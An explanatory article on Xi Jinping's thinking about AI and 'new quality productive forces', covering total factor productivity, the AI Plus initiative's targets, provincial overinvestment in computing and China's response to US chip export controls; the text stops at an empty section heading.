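# Xi Jinping on AI, new quality productive forces and technological self-reliance

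## New quality productive forces and the place of AI in Xi's economic thinking

Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, president of China and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Party post carries the most power, because the Party sets the line that ministries and provinces follow. Since September 2023, Xi has summed up the economic part of that line as "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), meaning production that grows through innovation and higher productivity instead of ever more capital and labour. Chinese officials and academics often put artificial intelligence at the centre of the idea. It is less clear whether Xi does, because the answer depends on which texts one reads.

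Most of what Xi tells Chinese officials about AI reaches the public second-hand. The Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen top leaders, holds regular study sessions. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, these take place roughly every six weeks, and each covers a single subject, with lectures by outside experts and a speech by Xi. The sessions also send signals to lower officials. Instead of hearing the speech, the public gets a readout, an official summary from the state news agency Xinhua in which many paragraphs open with "Xi Jinping pointed out" or "Xi Jinping emphasized". DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* noted that Xinhua's reports were the fullest public accounts of both sessions on AI, in 2018 and 2025.

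Qiushi later publishes some of Xi's speeches, in whole or in part. Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing new quality productive forces to be published* (2025) calls it "a flagship magazine of the CPC Central Committee". A Qiushi text carries Xi's name and phrasing, so it is better evidence of his thinking than a readout, though editors still choose what to print.

The other important document is the Five-Year Plan, which sets national goals and major projects. In a speech to senior officials, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话*, Xi (2026) counted fourteen such plans since 1949 and described them as the way to turn the Party's positions into the will of the state. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. AI has become more prominent over the last three plans. In the Xinhua article *习近平总书记指引人工智能发展与治理*, Zhang, Sun and Gong (2026) point out that the thirteenth plan mentioned AI, the fourteenth listed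 it among seven frontier fields for research, and the fifteenth requires an economy-wide programme called AI Plus.

### From "strategic technology" to a new slogan

The Politburo first studied AI on 31 October 2018, a little over a year after the government published its national AI development plan. Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave the lecture. In the readout, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), Xi applied the word "strategic" to AI in four ways. He said that AI bears on the strategic question of whether China can seize the new industrial revolution, and that it is the strategic technology leading that revolution, a strategic handhold for gaining the initiative in global technological competition, and a strategic resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity. Zhang and colleagues still quoted all four in July 2026.

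A less famous passage in the same readout matters more for the economics. Xi wanted AI to help "raise the productivity of all factors", a literal rendering of the Chinese term for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. He tied AI to this measure almost five years before the slogan "new quality productive forces" existed.

Xi introduced the slogan with little emphasis while touring Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province of grain, forests and heavy industry, from 6 to 8 September 2023. The official English account, Xinhua's *Xi urges Heilongjiang to firmly grasp strategic position in China's overall development* (2023), is largely about forestry, flood repairs and farming. One sentence calls for pooling scientific resources to guide emerging and future industries "so as to form new productive forces", but the account does not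 mention AI. China Policy's *Xi calls for 'new-quality forces of production'* (2023) translated the phrase differently and cited a think tank's observation that official communications had never used the Chinese term before. That December, at the annual conference where the leadership sets economic priorities, Xi linked the term to "disruptive and cutting-edge technologies", again without singling out any particular technology.

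### The speech of 31 January 2024

Xi explained the term at a Politburo study session on 31 January 2024. This time Politburo members studied on their own and compared notes instead of hearing a lecture from an outside expert, according to the readout in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*. Qiushi later printed the whole speech, which gives a rare chance to see what a readout leaves out. In the full text, Xi (2024), in *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*, admitted "no fundamental change" in China's dependence on others for core technologies, and complained that some leading officials only pay lip service to high-quality development while others are incompetent. Xinhua reduced this to a remark that many constraints remain, and omitted a passage on the need for both the "visible hand" of government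 and the "invisible hand" of the market. The readouts on AI probably have similar gaps.

The definition survived in both versions. New quality productive forces are an advanced form of productivity in which innovation leads and which has left the traditional growth path behind. Xi named three things that bring them about: revolutionary breakthroughs in technology, innovative allocation of production factors, and deep transformation of industries. Their content is an upgrade of "laborers, means of labor, subjects of labor" and of the way these combine. Their "core sign", in the CSIS translation, is a significant rise in total factor productivity. (The English edition of Qiushi blurs this last point. There the productivity rise is one more item in the list, and the words that make it the test have gone.)

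"Productive forces" is a Marxist term. *Developing new, high-quality productive forces* (Lan, 2023) explains it to foreign readers as the combined power of labour and the means of production. In a car plant, the labourers are the welders, the means of labour are their tools, and the subject of labour is the steel they work on. Qiushi's official commentary *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024) updates each element, with skilled specialists replacing people who do repetitive work, advanced tools replacing old ones, and data joining physical materials as a subject of labour.

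Xi called productive forces the final cause of all social and political change, and Marxist doctrine holds that "relations of production" (who owns, who manages, how income is divided) must fit them. A claim about technology is therefore also an argument for reform, and Xi used it in the speech to call for freer movement of production factors, changes to the way China organises science and trains talent, and an income system that realises the market value of knowledge.

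In *China's Vision for Promoting "New Quality Productive Forces"*, Chi Hung Kwan, an economist at Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, translates the concept into standard economics. In Kwan's account, the productive forces correspond to the input side of a production function, the formula that relates an economy's inputs to its output. Output can rise because there is more of each input or because the inputs become more productive, and Xi wants the second. Kwan's account also shows that much of the programme does not depend on any particular invention. China freed its markets for goods long before its markets for land, labour and capital. Easing household registration, which ties people's rights to their home district, would raise total factor productivity by letting workers move to more productive jobs, even without new machines.

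### Where AI comes in

Xi did not name AI in the January 2024 speech, though he gave green technology its own section. The closest passages are about disruptive technologies, the digital economy, and data as a factor of production.

A larger sample shows the same pattern. In November 2025 Qiushi published *因地制宜发展新质生产力*, a collection of fifteen extracts from Xi's remarks on new quality productive forces between September 2023 and April 2025. Xi names AI once in these extracts, on 24 June 2024, in a list with next-generation information technology, quantum technology, biotechnology, new energy and new materials.

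People other than Xi have made the stronger claim that AI drives new quality productive forces. Premier Li Qiang, who heads the government, called AI "an important engine" of these forces in March 2024 on a tour that included the technology company Baidu, according to CGTN's *Chinese premier says AI vital engine for new quality productive forces* (2024). He linked the two again in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). A month later, Chen Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described AI Plus as an expected key driver of these forces in China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026). Xiang, Zhang and Wu's *人工智能赋能新质生产力发展* gives the academic case for this view. It argues that long-run growth comes from a few general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computers,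 which spread to most industries, keep getting cheaper and make further invention easier, and that AI is the next one.

Xi has since moved towards that position. In the January 2026 speech to senior officials, Xi described the new technological revolution as "represented by" AI and said it was creating new ways of producing, living, learning and working. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called AI a new engine of world growth and an accelerator of the shift from old growth drivers to new ones (People's Daily, 2026). Both statements rank AI first among technologies without redefining new quality productive forces as AI. In the January speech, Xi advised officials to suit those forces to local conditions and not to discard the strengths of traditional industry. Ten days later, Xi's speech on future industries, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026), tied the term to quantum technology, biomanufacturing,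 hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks.

Xi seems to have offered a general theory of growth and, separately, a high assessment of AI. The premier and the commentators combined the two into the claim that "AI is the engine". Xi has never objected to this claim, and the 2018 readout partly supports it.

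### The test: total factor productivity

Xi's test has an exact meaning in economics. Growth accounting starts from measured output and subtracts what the growth of capital and labour can explain:

*Total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)*

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year output grows by 5%, the stock of machines and buildings grows by 6%, the quantity of labour shrinks by 0.5%, and each share is one half. Capital then contributes 0.5 × 6 = 3 percentage points of growth, and labour contributes 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The remaining 5 − 3 + 0.25 = 2.25 percentage points, a little under half of growth, come from using inputs better.

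The formula shows why the measure appeals to the leader of an ageing country. Xi told officials in January 2026 that China's population had moved from growth to decline. With labour shrinking, output can grow only through more capital or higher productivity, and capital has to grow by 2% to raise output by 1%.

The result is also sensitive to its inputs. Raising the capital share in the example from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the result from 2.25% to 1.6%. Keeping equal shares but measuring capital growth as 7% lowers it to 1.75%. Capital stocks are hard to measure in any country, so two careful economists can disagree by half a percentage point or more about the same year.

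Chinese officials mostly publish other kinds of progress figures. In June 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, reported to the national legislature on new quality productive forces (translated in NPC Observer's *State Council's June 2025 Report*, 2025). The achievements it lists include a 22.2% rise in chip output in 2024, more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and more than 13 million new energy vehicles made in a year. The chapter on achievements gives no figure for total factor productivity, although Xi had made it the core sign seventeen months earlier. Sun (2026), a reporter for the statistics bureau's newspaper, writes that "new drivers", meaning high-end manufacturing, the digital and intelligent economy and modern services, contributed over 40% of growth in the first half of 2026.

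That is a share of growth by sector, which is easy to mistake for productivity. If a chip industry increases its plant, workforce and output by 30% each, it adds a good deal to national growth, but its total factor productivity does not change.

Even a good productivity estimate would reveal little about AI's contribution, because the formula's residual combines it with the effects of better management, workers moving to better jobs, idle factories restarting and measurement error. A new data centre also counts as capital from the day it opens, while the gains from using it may take years, so an AI boom can lower measured productivity before raising it. Xiang and colleagues make a similar point about the steam engine, which displaced muscle, wind and water power only when it was closely combined with textiles, transport and metallurgy, nearly a century after Watt's improvements. Neither a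 weak nor a strong productivity figure today would therefore settle the case for AI. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing firms or industries that adopted AI with similar ones that did not.

### Is the term too vague?

Two days after the January 2024 session, the research firm Trivium China complained that "new quality productive forces" had become a buzzword with little explanation of what it meant. Trivium China's *Xi's big idea* (2024) credited Xi with finally setting a metric, but found nothing clear on how officials should foster innovation. The full speech, later printed in Qiushi, clarified matters only somewhat. In it, Xi listed five fields of work (science, industry, green development, institutions and talent) without ranking them, and put no number or date on the productivity rise.

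At a meeting with business leaders and experts in May 2024, Xi asked whether new quality productive forces were simply the same as emerging industries, and answered that upgrading a traditional industry also counts. He said officials should not fixate on the "new three" (electric vehicles, lithium batteries and solar cells), and that each place should choose according to its own resources, industries and research base. On this view, the term is deliberately loose so that a steel town and a software city can follow the direction Beijing sets in different ways.

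This defence is reasonable for a slogan but weaker for a policy guide. If any upgrade of any industry counts, a mayor cannot use the term to decide which projects to refuse. The State Council's list of successes includes a deep-sea drilling ship, tractors and carbon trading. Local officials also seem to have understood the term more narrowly than Xi intended. Xinhua's *Blazing a high-quality development path suited to local conditions* (2026) acknowledged that some regions rushed into AI and computing projects in its name. Xi warned against rushing in March 2024, again that May, and twice in January 2026. He has had to repeat the warning for nearly two years, probably because officials did not understand it or because he left in place the incentives that made them rush.

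### Who will buy the output?

The other main objection concerns demand. Xi's definition covers only the production side of the economy, including workers, tools, materials and industries, and his January 2024 speech does not mention household consumption. Critics argue that if families save heavily and spend cautiously, helping factories make more and better goods leads to unsold stock, price wars and dependence on foreign buyers. The State Council's own report lends this some support. In it, the council acknowledges supply–demand imbalances in some industries and "involution-style" competition, the Chinese expression for rivals wearing each other down with no gain to anyone.

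The objection also matters for Xi's test. Weak demand lowers measured total factor productivity, however advanced the machines are, because a half-idle factory still counts as capital.

Xi replies that demand already comes first. Xinhua's *《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章《当前经济工作的重点任务》* (2026) summarises a December 2025 speech in which he lists building a strong domestic market as the first task for 2026, with a campaign to boost consumption and a plan to raise household incomes. Innovation and new quality productive forces come second. In January 2026 Xi said that domestic demand should be the main driver of growth and that the state should invest in people as well as in things.

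These are real commitments, but other statements favour industry. In the same January speech, Xi defended the decision to put a modern industrial system first among the tasks of the new Five-Year Plan, calling it the product of careful thought. Industry therefore comes first in the five-year plan, even though demand comes first in the one-year plan. *习近平总书记为发展新质生产力作出新指引* (Yan and Li, 2026) reports that Xi said in March 2026 that China should not look only at GDP growth, that what is growing now is hard strength, and that the goal is new quality productive forces. The State Council's statistic that domestic demand supplied 69.7% of growth in 2024 does little to settle whether demand or industry has priority, because domestic demand includes investment in new chip plants as well as family spending in restaurants.

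### The claim at Shenzhen

On 18 November 2026 Xi addressed business leaders in Shenzhen at a summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies. After reporting growth of 4.6% for the first three quarters, he said, "New quality productive forces are developing more quickly" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). That sentence did not mention AI, but Xi also presented China as a vast testing ground for farm robots, driverless cars and drone delivery. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he described the digital economy and AI as "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

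The evidence for the claim is good if it means that high-technology industries are growing fast. Sun reports that chip output rose 23.1% in the first half of 2026 and that value added in AI-related industries such as chipmaking and smart in-car equipment grew by more than 30%. "More quickly" is harder to support, because chip output grew at nearly the same rate, 22.2%, in 2024.

By Xi's own test, the claim remains unresolved. The only number he gave with it was the 4.6% growth rate, which is near the bottom of the government's target range of 4.5% to 5% for the year and does not by itself measure productivity. In the illustrative economy above, with capital and labour growing as before, output growth of 4.6% would mean that total factor productivity growth fell from 2.25% to 1.85%. Productivity growth would exceed 2.25% only if capital growth had slowed to below 5.2%. That could well have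 happened, since Xi was calling in December 2025 for investment to stop falling, and the capital stock grows more slowly when investment falls. Productivity growth may then have picked up while output growth stayed modest, but confirming this would require an estimate of China's capital stock.

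## The AI Plus initiative: spreading AI through the economy

AI Plus (人工智能+) is the government programme that turns the theory into instructions for ministries, provinces and firms. Premier Li Qiang introduced the phrase in his March 2024 government work report, the premier's annual address to the national legislature. He renewed the commitment in 2025 and in 2026, when he also called for large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

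Xi's own role in AI Plus is less clear. At the April 2025 Politburo session, according to the readout summarised in *Politburo studies AI developments*, he asked officials to put real-world applications first, to use AI to upgrade traditional industries, and to support it through taxes and government purchasing. In July 2026 he told a national science meeting that research should be application-oriented, according to Xinhua's *Turning China's innovation moments into lasting momentum* (2026). In these remarks he described the aims of AI Plus without naming it. Zhang and colleagues, who collected Xi's main remarks on AI, do not quote him on AI Plus.

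Xi told the Central Committee that he had led the group that drafted the Party's proposals for that plan, with Li as one of four deputies. On 9 October 2026, the Central Committee and the State Council jointly ordered full implementation of AI Plus, as Zhang Rui reported in National Business Daily (2026). The initiative's name and detailed targets therefore come from Li's government, while Xi supplied the direction and the Party's authority.

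### Six areas and three dates

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the initiative's main text, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, on 26 August 2025. It instructs every province and ministry to act in six areas and makes the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, responsible for coordination. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by the EU-backed project EUCLERA, keeps the same six areas and adds detail.

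| Area | What the August 2025 opinions ask for | Examples of detail in the Five-Year Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, open research datasets | Work with life sciences, new materials and new energy |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and services; smart farm machinery | Running power grids, forecasting wind and solar output |
| Consumption | AI assistants, phones, cars, robots and wearables | AI "experience centres" |
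| People's livelihoods | AI teaching, assisted diagnosis, elder care, new ways of working | Assisted diagnosis in primary-level clinics |
| Governance | City operations, government services, disaster prevention, public security | Market supervision and workplace safety |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the UN | A World AI Cooperation Organization |

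The State Council wants AI to be deeply integrated into all six areas by 2027, with a "penetration rate" above 70% for new-generation smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user). By 2030, the rate should exceed 90% and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", a goal with no numerical target.

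The Five-Year Plan's box on AI Plus gives no percentages, but the surrounding chapters call for clusters of data centres at national hubs, public purchasing and leasing of compute, cheaper access for small firms, and good datasets for manufacturing, energy, transport, health, education and finance. They also call for exploring ways to develop general AI, which has fed a debate about how far China's focus on applications goes.

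Li's government expects wider use of AI to improve the technology. According to the official readout of a State Council meeting on 16 October 2026, Li and colleagues wanted applications to drive innovation, and cited China's complete range of industries, its many settings for trying AI and its engineering strength. Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, explained the reasoning to National Business Daily. Using a model to inspect parts on a working production line produces records of real faults. Those records improve the model, and the better model attracts more customers. Pan would therefore begin with advanced manufacturing, followed by connected cars and then public services.

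The loop depends on factories sharing their records, which they have reason to keep from competitors. If they don't share them, each firm's system learns only from that firm's faults.

### What the 70% and 90% count

The two targets refer to devices and agents, which is narrower than the share of the economy that will use AI. The State Council gives no method of counting, so the rate could be a share of people, households, firms, devices sold or devices in use. A local version, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90% target for "terminals, agents and other applications", which leaves open what else counts.

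Counting sales can give a much higher figure than counting phones in use. Suppose people keep a phone for four years, total sales stay level, and AI phones make up 20%, 40%, 55% and 70% of sales in four successive years. At the end of the fourth year, AI phones make up 70% of that year's sales but about 46% of phones in use, which is the average of the four years. Neither figure measures whether people have used the AI features.

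Device sales alone could bring China much closer to the target. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*, report that the NDRC counted more than 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices shipped in 2025, and expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026. Many of these sales are routine replacements of old hardware.

The NDRC also publishes a rate of "over 80%" for the penetration of AI in "key industries". The 2027 target measures something else, so this figure doesn't show that China has beaten it early. The NDRC gave the figure in July 2026, and Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) repeated it in December. Neither account explains which industries are key, or whether a steelworks with one AI camera counts the same as one that runs its furnaces with AI.

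Some of this use may be shallow, judging by another figure in the July briefing. The NDRC counted over 20 million visits a month to AI-native office agents, or only about a million people if each opens one once a day on twenty working days. The category is narrow and probably leaves out general chatbots and AI inside other software, so the true number of office users must be higher. The briefing also put daily use of AI models at hundreds of trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. All three figures would be consistent with heavy use by some firms and light use by most.

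### From Beijing to the factory floor

The August 2025 opinions ask for AI in every phase of industry, from design to after-sales service. Four months later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other central bodies turned this into numerical targets for manufacturing. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) set goals for 2027 that include deep use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing, 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical applications and 1,000 model enterprises for others to copy.

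The ministries then asked local governments to help pay. They suggested "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what a firm pays for processing power or for the use of an AI model. If a voucher covers 30% of a one-million-yuan bill, for example, the firm pays 700,000 yuan and the local government pays the rest. The vouchers are meant to attract smaller manufacturers that would not risk the full price on an unproven tool.

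Factories need evidence that an AI tool works before they buy it. To provide it, the NDRC has set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where firms try AI on real problems and turn the results into standards. Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software in Jinan, Shandong province, and plans 20 demonstration projects, Xinhua reported.

Shenzhen, which has many suppliers and many factories that can use them, is further along. It released an AI action plan for 2026–2028 in September, and its core AI industry had revenue of about 220 billion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *In Shenzhen, a glimpse into the future of Asia-Pacific AI cooperation* (2026). SmartMore, which has a research centre there, makes inspection systems that find defects too small to see. The company says it has served more than 730 enterprises worldwide.

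The evidence that customers benefit is weak. A customer gains if it ships fewer faulty parts or needs fewer hours of inspection, and SmartMore's customer count measures neither. SmartMore also works with partners in Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia, so AI Plus does not account for all its business. China Central Television (2026) reported that the NDRC had counted more than 56,000 "smart factories" nationwide by November 2026, but that count does not measure how much more each worker or machine produces.

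### Revenue and wider gains

Officially, the size of China's core AI industry in 2025 was over 1.2 trillion yuan. The industry ministry still gave that figure in October 2026, along with a count of more than 6,600 AI companies, according to Yicai (2026). The NDRC put "AI-related" industry at over one trillion yuan for 2025 and forecast growth above 30% for 2026. The two labels may not cover the same firms, so it is unwise to treat the figures as one series.

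Li's 2026 work report put China's 2025 GDP at 140.19 trillion yuan. The core industry's 1.2 trillion is less than 0.9% of that, and this probably overstates its share, because such totals usually add up revenue, whereas GDP counts only value added, meaning revenue minus what firms buy from other firms. If a chipmaker sells a chip for 100 yuan and a server maker builds it into a machine that sells for 150, their combined revenue is 250 yuan, but the value added is at most 150. So 30% growth in the core industry would directly add at most about a quarter of a percentage point to GDP growth.

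The case for AI Plus rests on the gains outside the AI industry. When a valve factory uses AI to waste less steel, the saving appears in the factory's accounts, not in AI revenue. Cheap models can even reduce AI revenue while increasing the gains elsewhere, since a free open-source model brings its maker little income while thousands of firms use it. A half-empty data centre, by contrast, earned money for those who built and equipped it but has so far helped few others.

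The evidence for those wider gains is weak. The figures above come from the agencies that run the programme or from companies that sell into it, and they mostly count installations, visits and sales. Wang Ruomeng, the NDRC official who briefs the press on AI Plus, spoke of AI's "enormous potential" to raise efficiency and save costs, a more cautious claim than saying it already has. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that many earlier applications never got past the sample-project phase. He expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first, because they can measure their gains.

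Vouchers would make it easier to compare similar firms with and without AI. If a city had more applicants than it could fund, researchers could compare output per worker in firms that just qualified and firms that just missed out. These firms are alike in most other ways, so a lasting gap would be better evidence of AI's effect on productivity than a count of smart factories.

### Jobs

To steer employment, the August 2025 opinions call for AI training, AI tools that assess employment risks, and investment in fields that create work. They also call for using agents in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In November 2026 Wang named mining, work at heights and disaster rescue as priorities, according to Yicai. Starting with these jobs is sensible for a country with a shrinking workforce.

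But Wang's own examples of AI already used in services were agents that review contracts, file customs and tax declarations and assess insurance claims. This is ordinary, safe office work of the kind many graduates look for. Firms adopt AI where it saves money, which may not be where the government would most like it to replace people.

National employment figures cannot show how AI Plus has affected jobs so far. Li reported 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025 and an average urban unemployment rate of 5.2%, but those figures also reflect the property slump, trade and other factors. They would barely change if a bank stopped hiring junior clerks. The official statements describe intentions and do not measure the initiative's effect on employment.

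### Should every province build it?

An awkward problem for the programme is that provinces tend to back the same industries, which Xi raised a month before the State Council published its opinions. At the Central Urban Work Conference in Beijing on 14 and 15 July 2025, he complained that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to a People's Daily report quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Bloomberg linked the question to worries about deflation at home and trade tensions abroad.

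Provincial plans already showed this pattern. In their work reports for 2024, Guizhou, Shandong, Anhui and Tianjin promised to expand AI computing. Guizhou wanted 200,000 AI chips and one of the largest computing capacities in the country.

Each of these plans can make sense locally even if all of them together do not. If ten provinces each build a data centre and the country has customers for six, the centres run 60% full on average. A governor still does better with a centre than without one, because the construction work and tax revenue stay in the province while the shortage of customers is spread across all ten. The same logic applies to car plants. Beijing also encourages the building, and analysts cited by Chinascope traced the rush to the central government's own calls for investment.

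The State Council's August opinions, issued six weeks after Xi's question, did not obviously help, because they told every region to carry out AI Plus. The two can be reconciled, since Xi was asking about building AI industries and the opinions are mostly about using AI. A farming province can rent compute from elsewhere and use it in farming. But local officials know that a new data centre is easier to show to a visiting superior than a thousand farmers who use less pesticide.

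Beijing has since tried to manage construction more tightly. The Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly development" of computing, only moderate expansion outside the hubs, national monitoring to match supply with demand, and feasibility studies for the very largest clusters. In July 2026 the NDRC said that regions should develop different strengths, National Business Daily reported. An official review of 2025, which Guiyang Daily (2026) printed in March, reported that the campaign against "involution-style" competition had already produced results and described a crackdown on problems in how local governments court investors.

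Construction as a whole has not slowed. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) (one EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second). By mid-October the ministry's latest figure was 2,592, about 19% more. This growth does not prove waste, because demand for AI is also growing fast and the national total includes both busy and idle data centers. The share of each province's capacity that customers use would show how much is idle.

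Local governments also remained ambitious after the rebuke. In July 2026 Chongqing set a goal of over 250 billion yuan for its core "intelligent economy" industries by 2030, more than Shenzhen's core AI revenue in 2025, though the two categories may differ. Chongqing is a huge manufacturing city and may well be one of the places that should build AI. A harder test is whether less suitable places hold back, and the government does not seem satisfied that they do. Fifteen months after Xi's question, an NDRC official explained that the October 2026 guidelines on new quality productive forces were meant to correct investment "divorced from reality" and a rush into emerging industries, Xinhua reported. This was much the same behaviour Xi had questioned, although the instructions had since changed.

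## Self-reliance in chips and software, and the response to US export controls

The best chips for the data centres that Chinese provinces are building come from foreign companies. Xi wants China to be able to make the technologies it depends on, a goal he calls "self-reliance and self-strengthening" (自立自强), or self-reliance for short. In pursuit of this goal, Beijing has since 2025 even turned away American chips that Washington was willing to sell and Chinese firms wanted to buy.

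### Why chips are the weak point

Training an AI model requires an enormous number of simple multiplications. AI chips, such as those made by the American company Nvidia, do thousands of them at once, and stacks of fast memory beside the processor keep it supplied with numbers. Training a large model takes many thousands of chips working in step. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is easier to split up because a small group of chips can handle each request.

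China can design such chips but struggles to manufacture them. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon with very short-wavelength light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, and each pass adds cost and increases the risk of a faulty chip. The fast memory comes mainly from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron. China also depends on foreign software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so switching to a Chinese chip means rewriting and retesting code.

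The US controls that began in October 2022 target several of these steps. Exporters need a licence, which the US government usually refuses, to send China chips above a set performance level or the advanced tools for making them. The rules also apply to foreign factories that use American technology, including those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The US tightened the limits in October 2023, after Nvidia sold China slightly slower versions of its chips. It added fast memory to the controls in December 2024. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. The H20 calculates far more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but has fast memory, which makes it useful for inference.

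### What Xi asked for in April 2025

On 15 April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 chip as well. Ten days later the Politburo held its second study session on AI, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi praised a leap in China's overall AI strength but acknowledged that "shortcomings remain" in basic theory and key core technologies. That acknowledgement appears in the bilingual readout printed by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, but not in the translation in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which keeps only the call to face the gaps.

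Xi wanted more basic research and a concentrated effort to master high-end chips and "foundational software", which covers operating systems and the programs that let AI models run on a given chip. He wanted the two to form an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system, where "controllable" means that no foreign government or company can cut off supply. Later in the readout, he uses the same word about AI itself in a passage on safety. Treating hardware and software together makes sense because developers will avoid even a fast chip if their code runs badly on it.

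The policy tools Xi named were intellectual property, public spending and taxes, government purchasing, access to facilities, and finance for science and technology. Government purchasing is important for chips because it gives a new domestic product its first customers while the product is still worse than its foreign competitor. Xi also asked for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure, more open sharing of data, AI teaching at every level of schooling, and better career support for researchers. Companies were to lead the work with universities, institutes and users.

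The readout names neither the United States nor any company, but Sinocism reasonably inferred that the session was bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese rival to Nvidia's.

Xi told officials to rely on the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), in which the state concentrates money, institutes and firms on chosen technologies. China built its atomic bomb under the older version, which worked by command. In the new one, the state picks the problem and supplies capital and early customers, while companies do much of the work and have to sell the result. For example, a national chip fund, now in a third phase with 344 billion yuan of capital, invests in chipmakers and their suppliers. The approach suits a known target, such as a lithography machine that already exists elsewhere, but it is riskier when nobody knows which design will win, because officials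 can keep supporting a bad choice for years.

In February 2026, at an information technology park in Beijing, Xi again called self-reliance in science and technology the "key" to building a great modern socialist country, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi's commitment to the people* (2026). The article also repeats a saying he has used since 2018, that China cannot ask for, buy or beg for core technologies. In July he told the national science academies to keep working to make China a leading country in science and technology by 2035, and asked for "more forceful measures" against problems in the country's research, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for advancing sci-tech innovation* (2026). He has also called the current Five-Year Plan a critical phase for tackling hard problems, according to Global Times' *'Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping'* (2026).

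### From the H20 to the H200

Washington reversed the H20 ban within months. In July 2025 it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials pressed Chinese firms to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

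In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, President Trump made a much better offer, saying that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful chip for training as well as inference. The US began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026 and attached a 25% charge, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By May it had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Reports of each buyer's allowance range from 75,000 to 100,000 chips.

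In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The delay was on the Chinese side, where every purchase needed separate approval from the NDRC, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In August ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 chips each, while regulators steered buyers towards keeping most of the rest in Hong Kong. Chinese customs was still blocking H200s in mid-September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), so the August deliveries seem to have been exceptions.

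About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. That revenue cannot have covered the whole Hong Kong stockpile, because it would come to only $4,000 a chip, far below the market price. Most of the stock was probably unsold or counted in another quarter's revenue.

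### The remote-access rule

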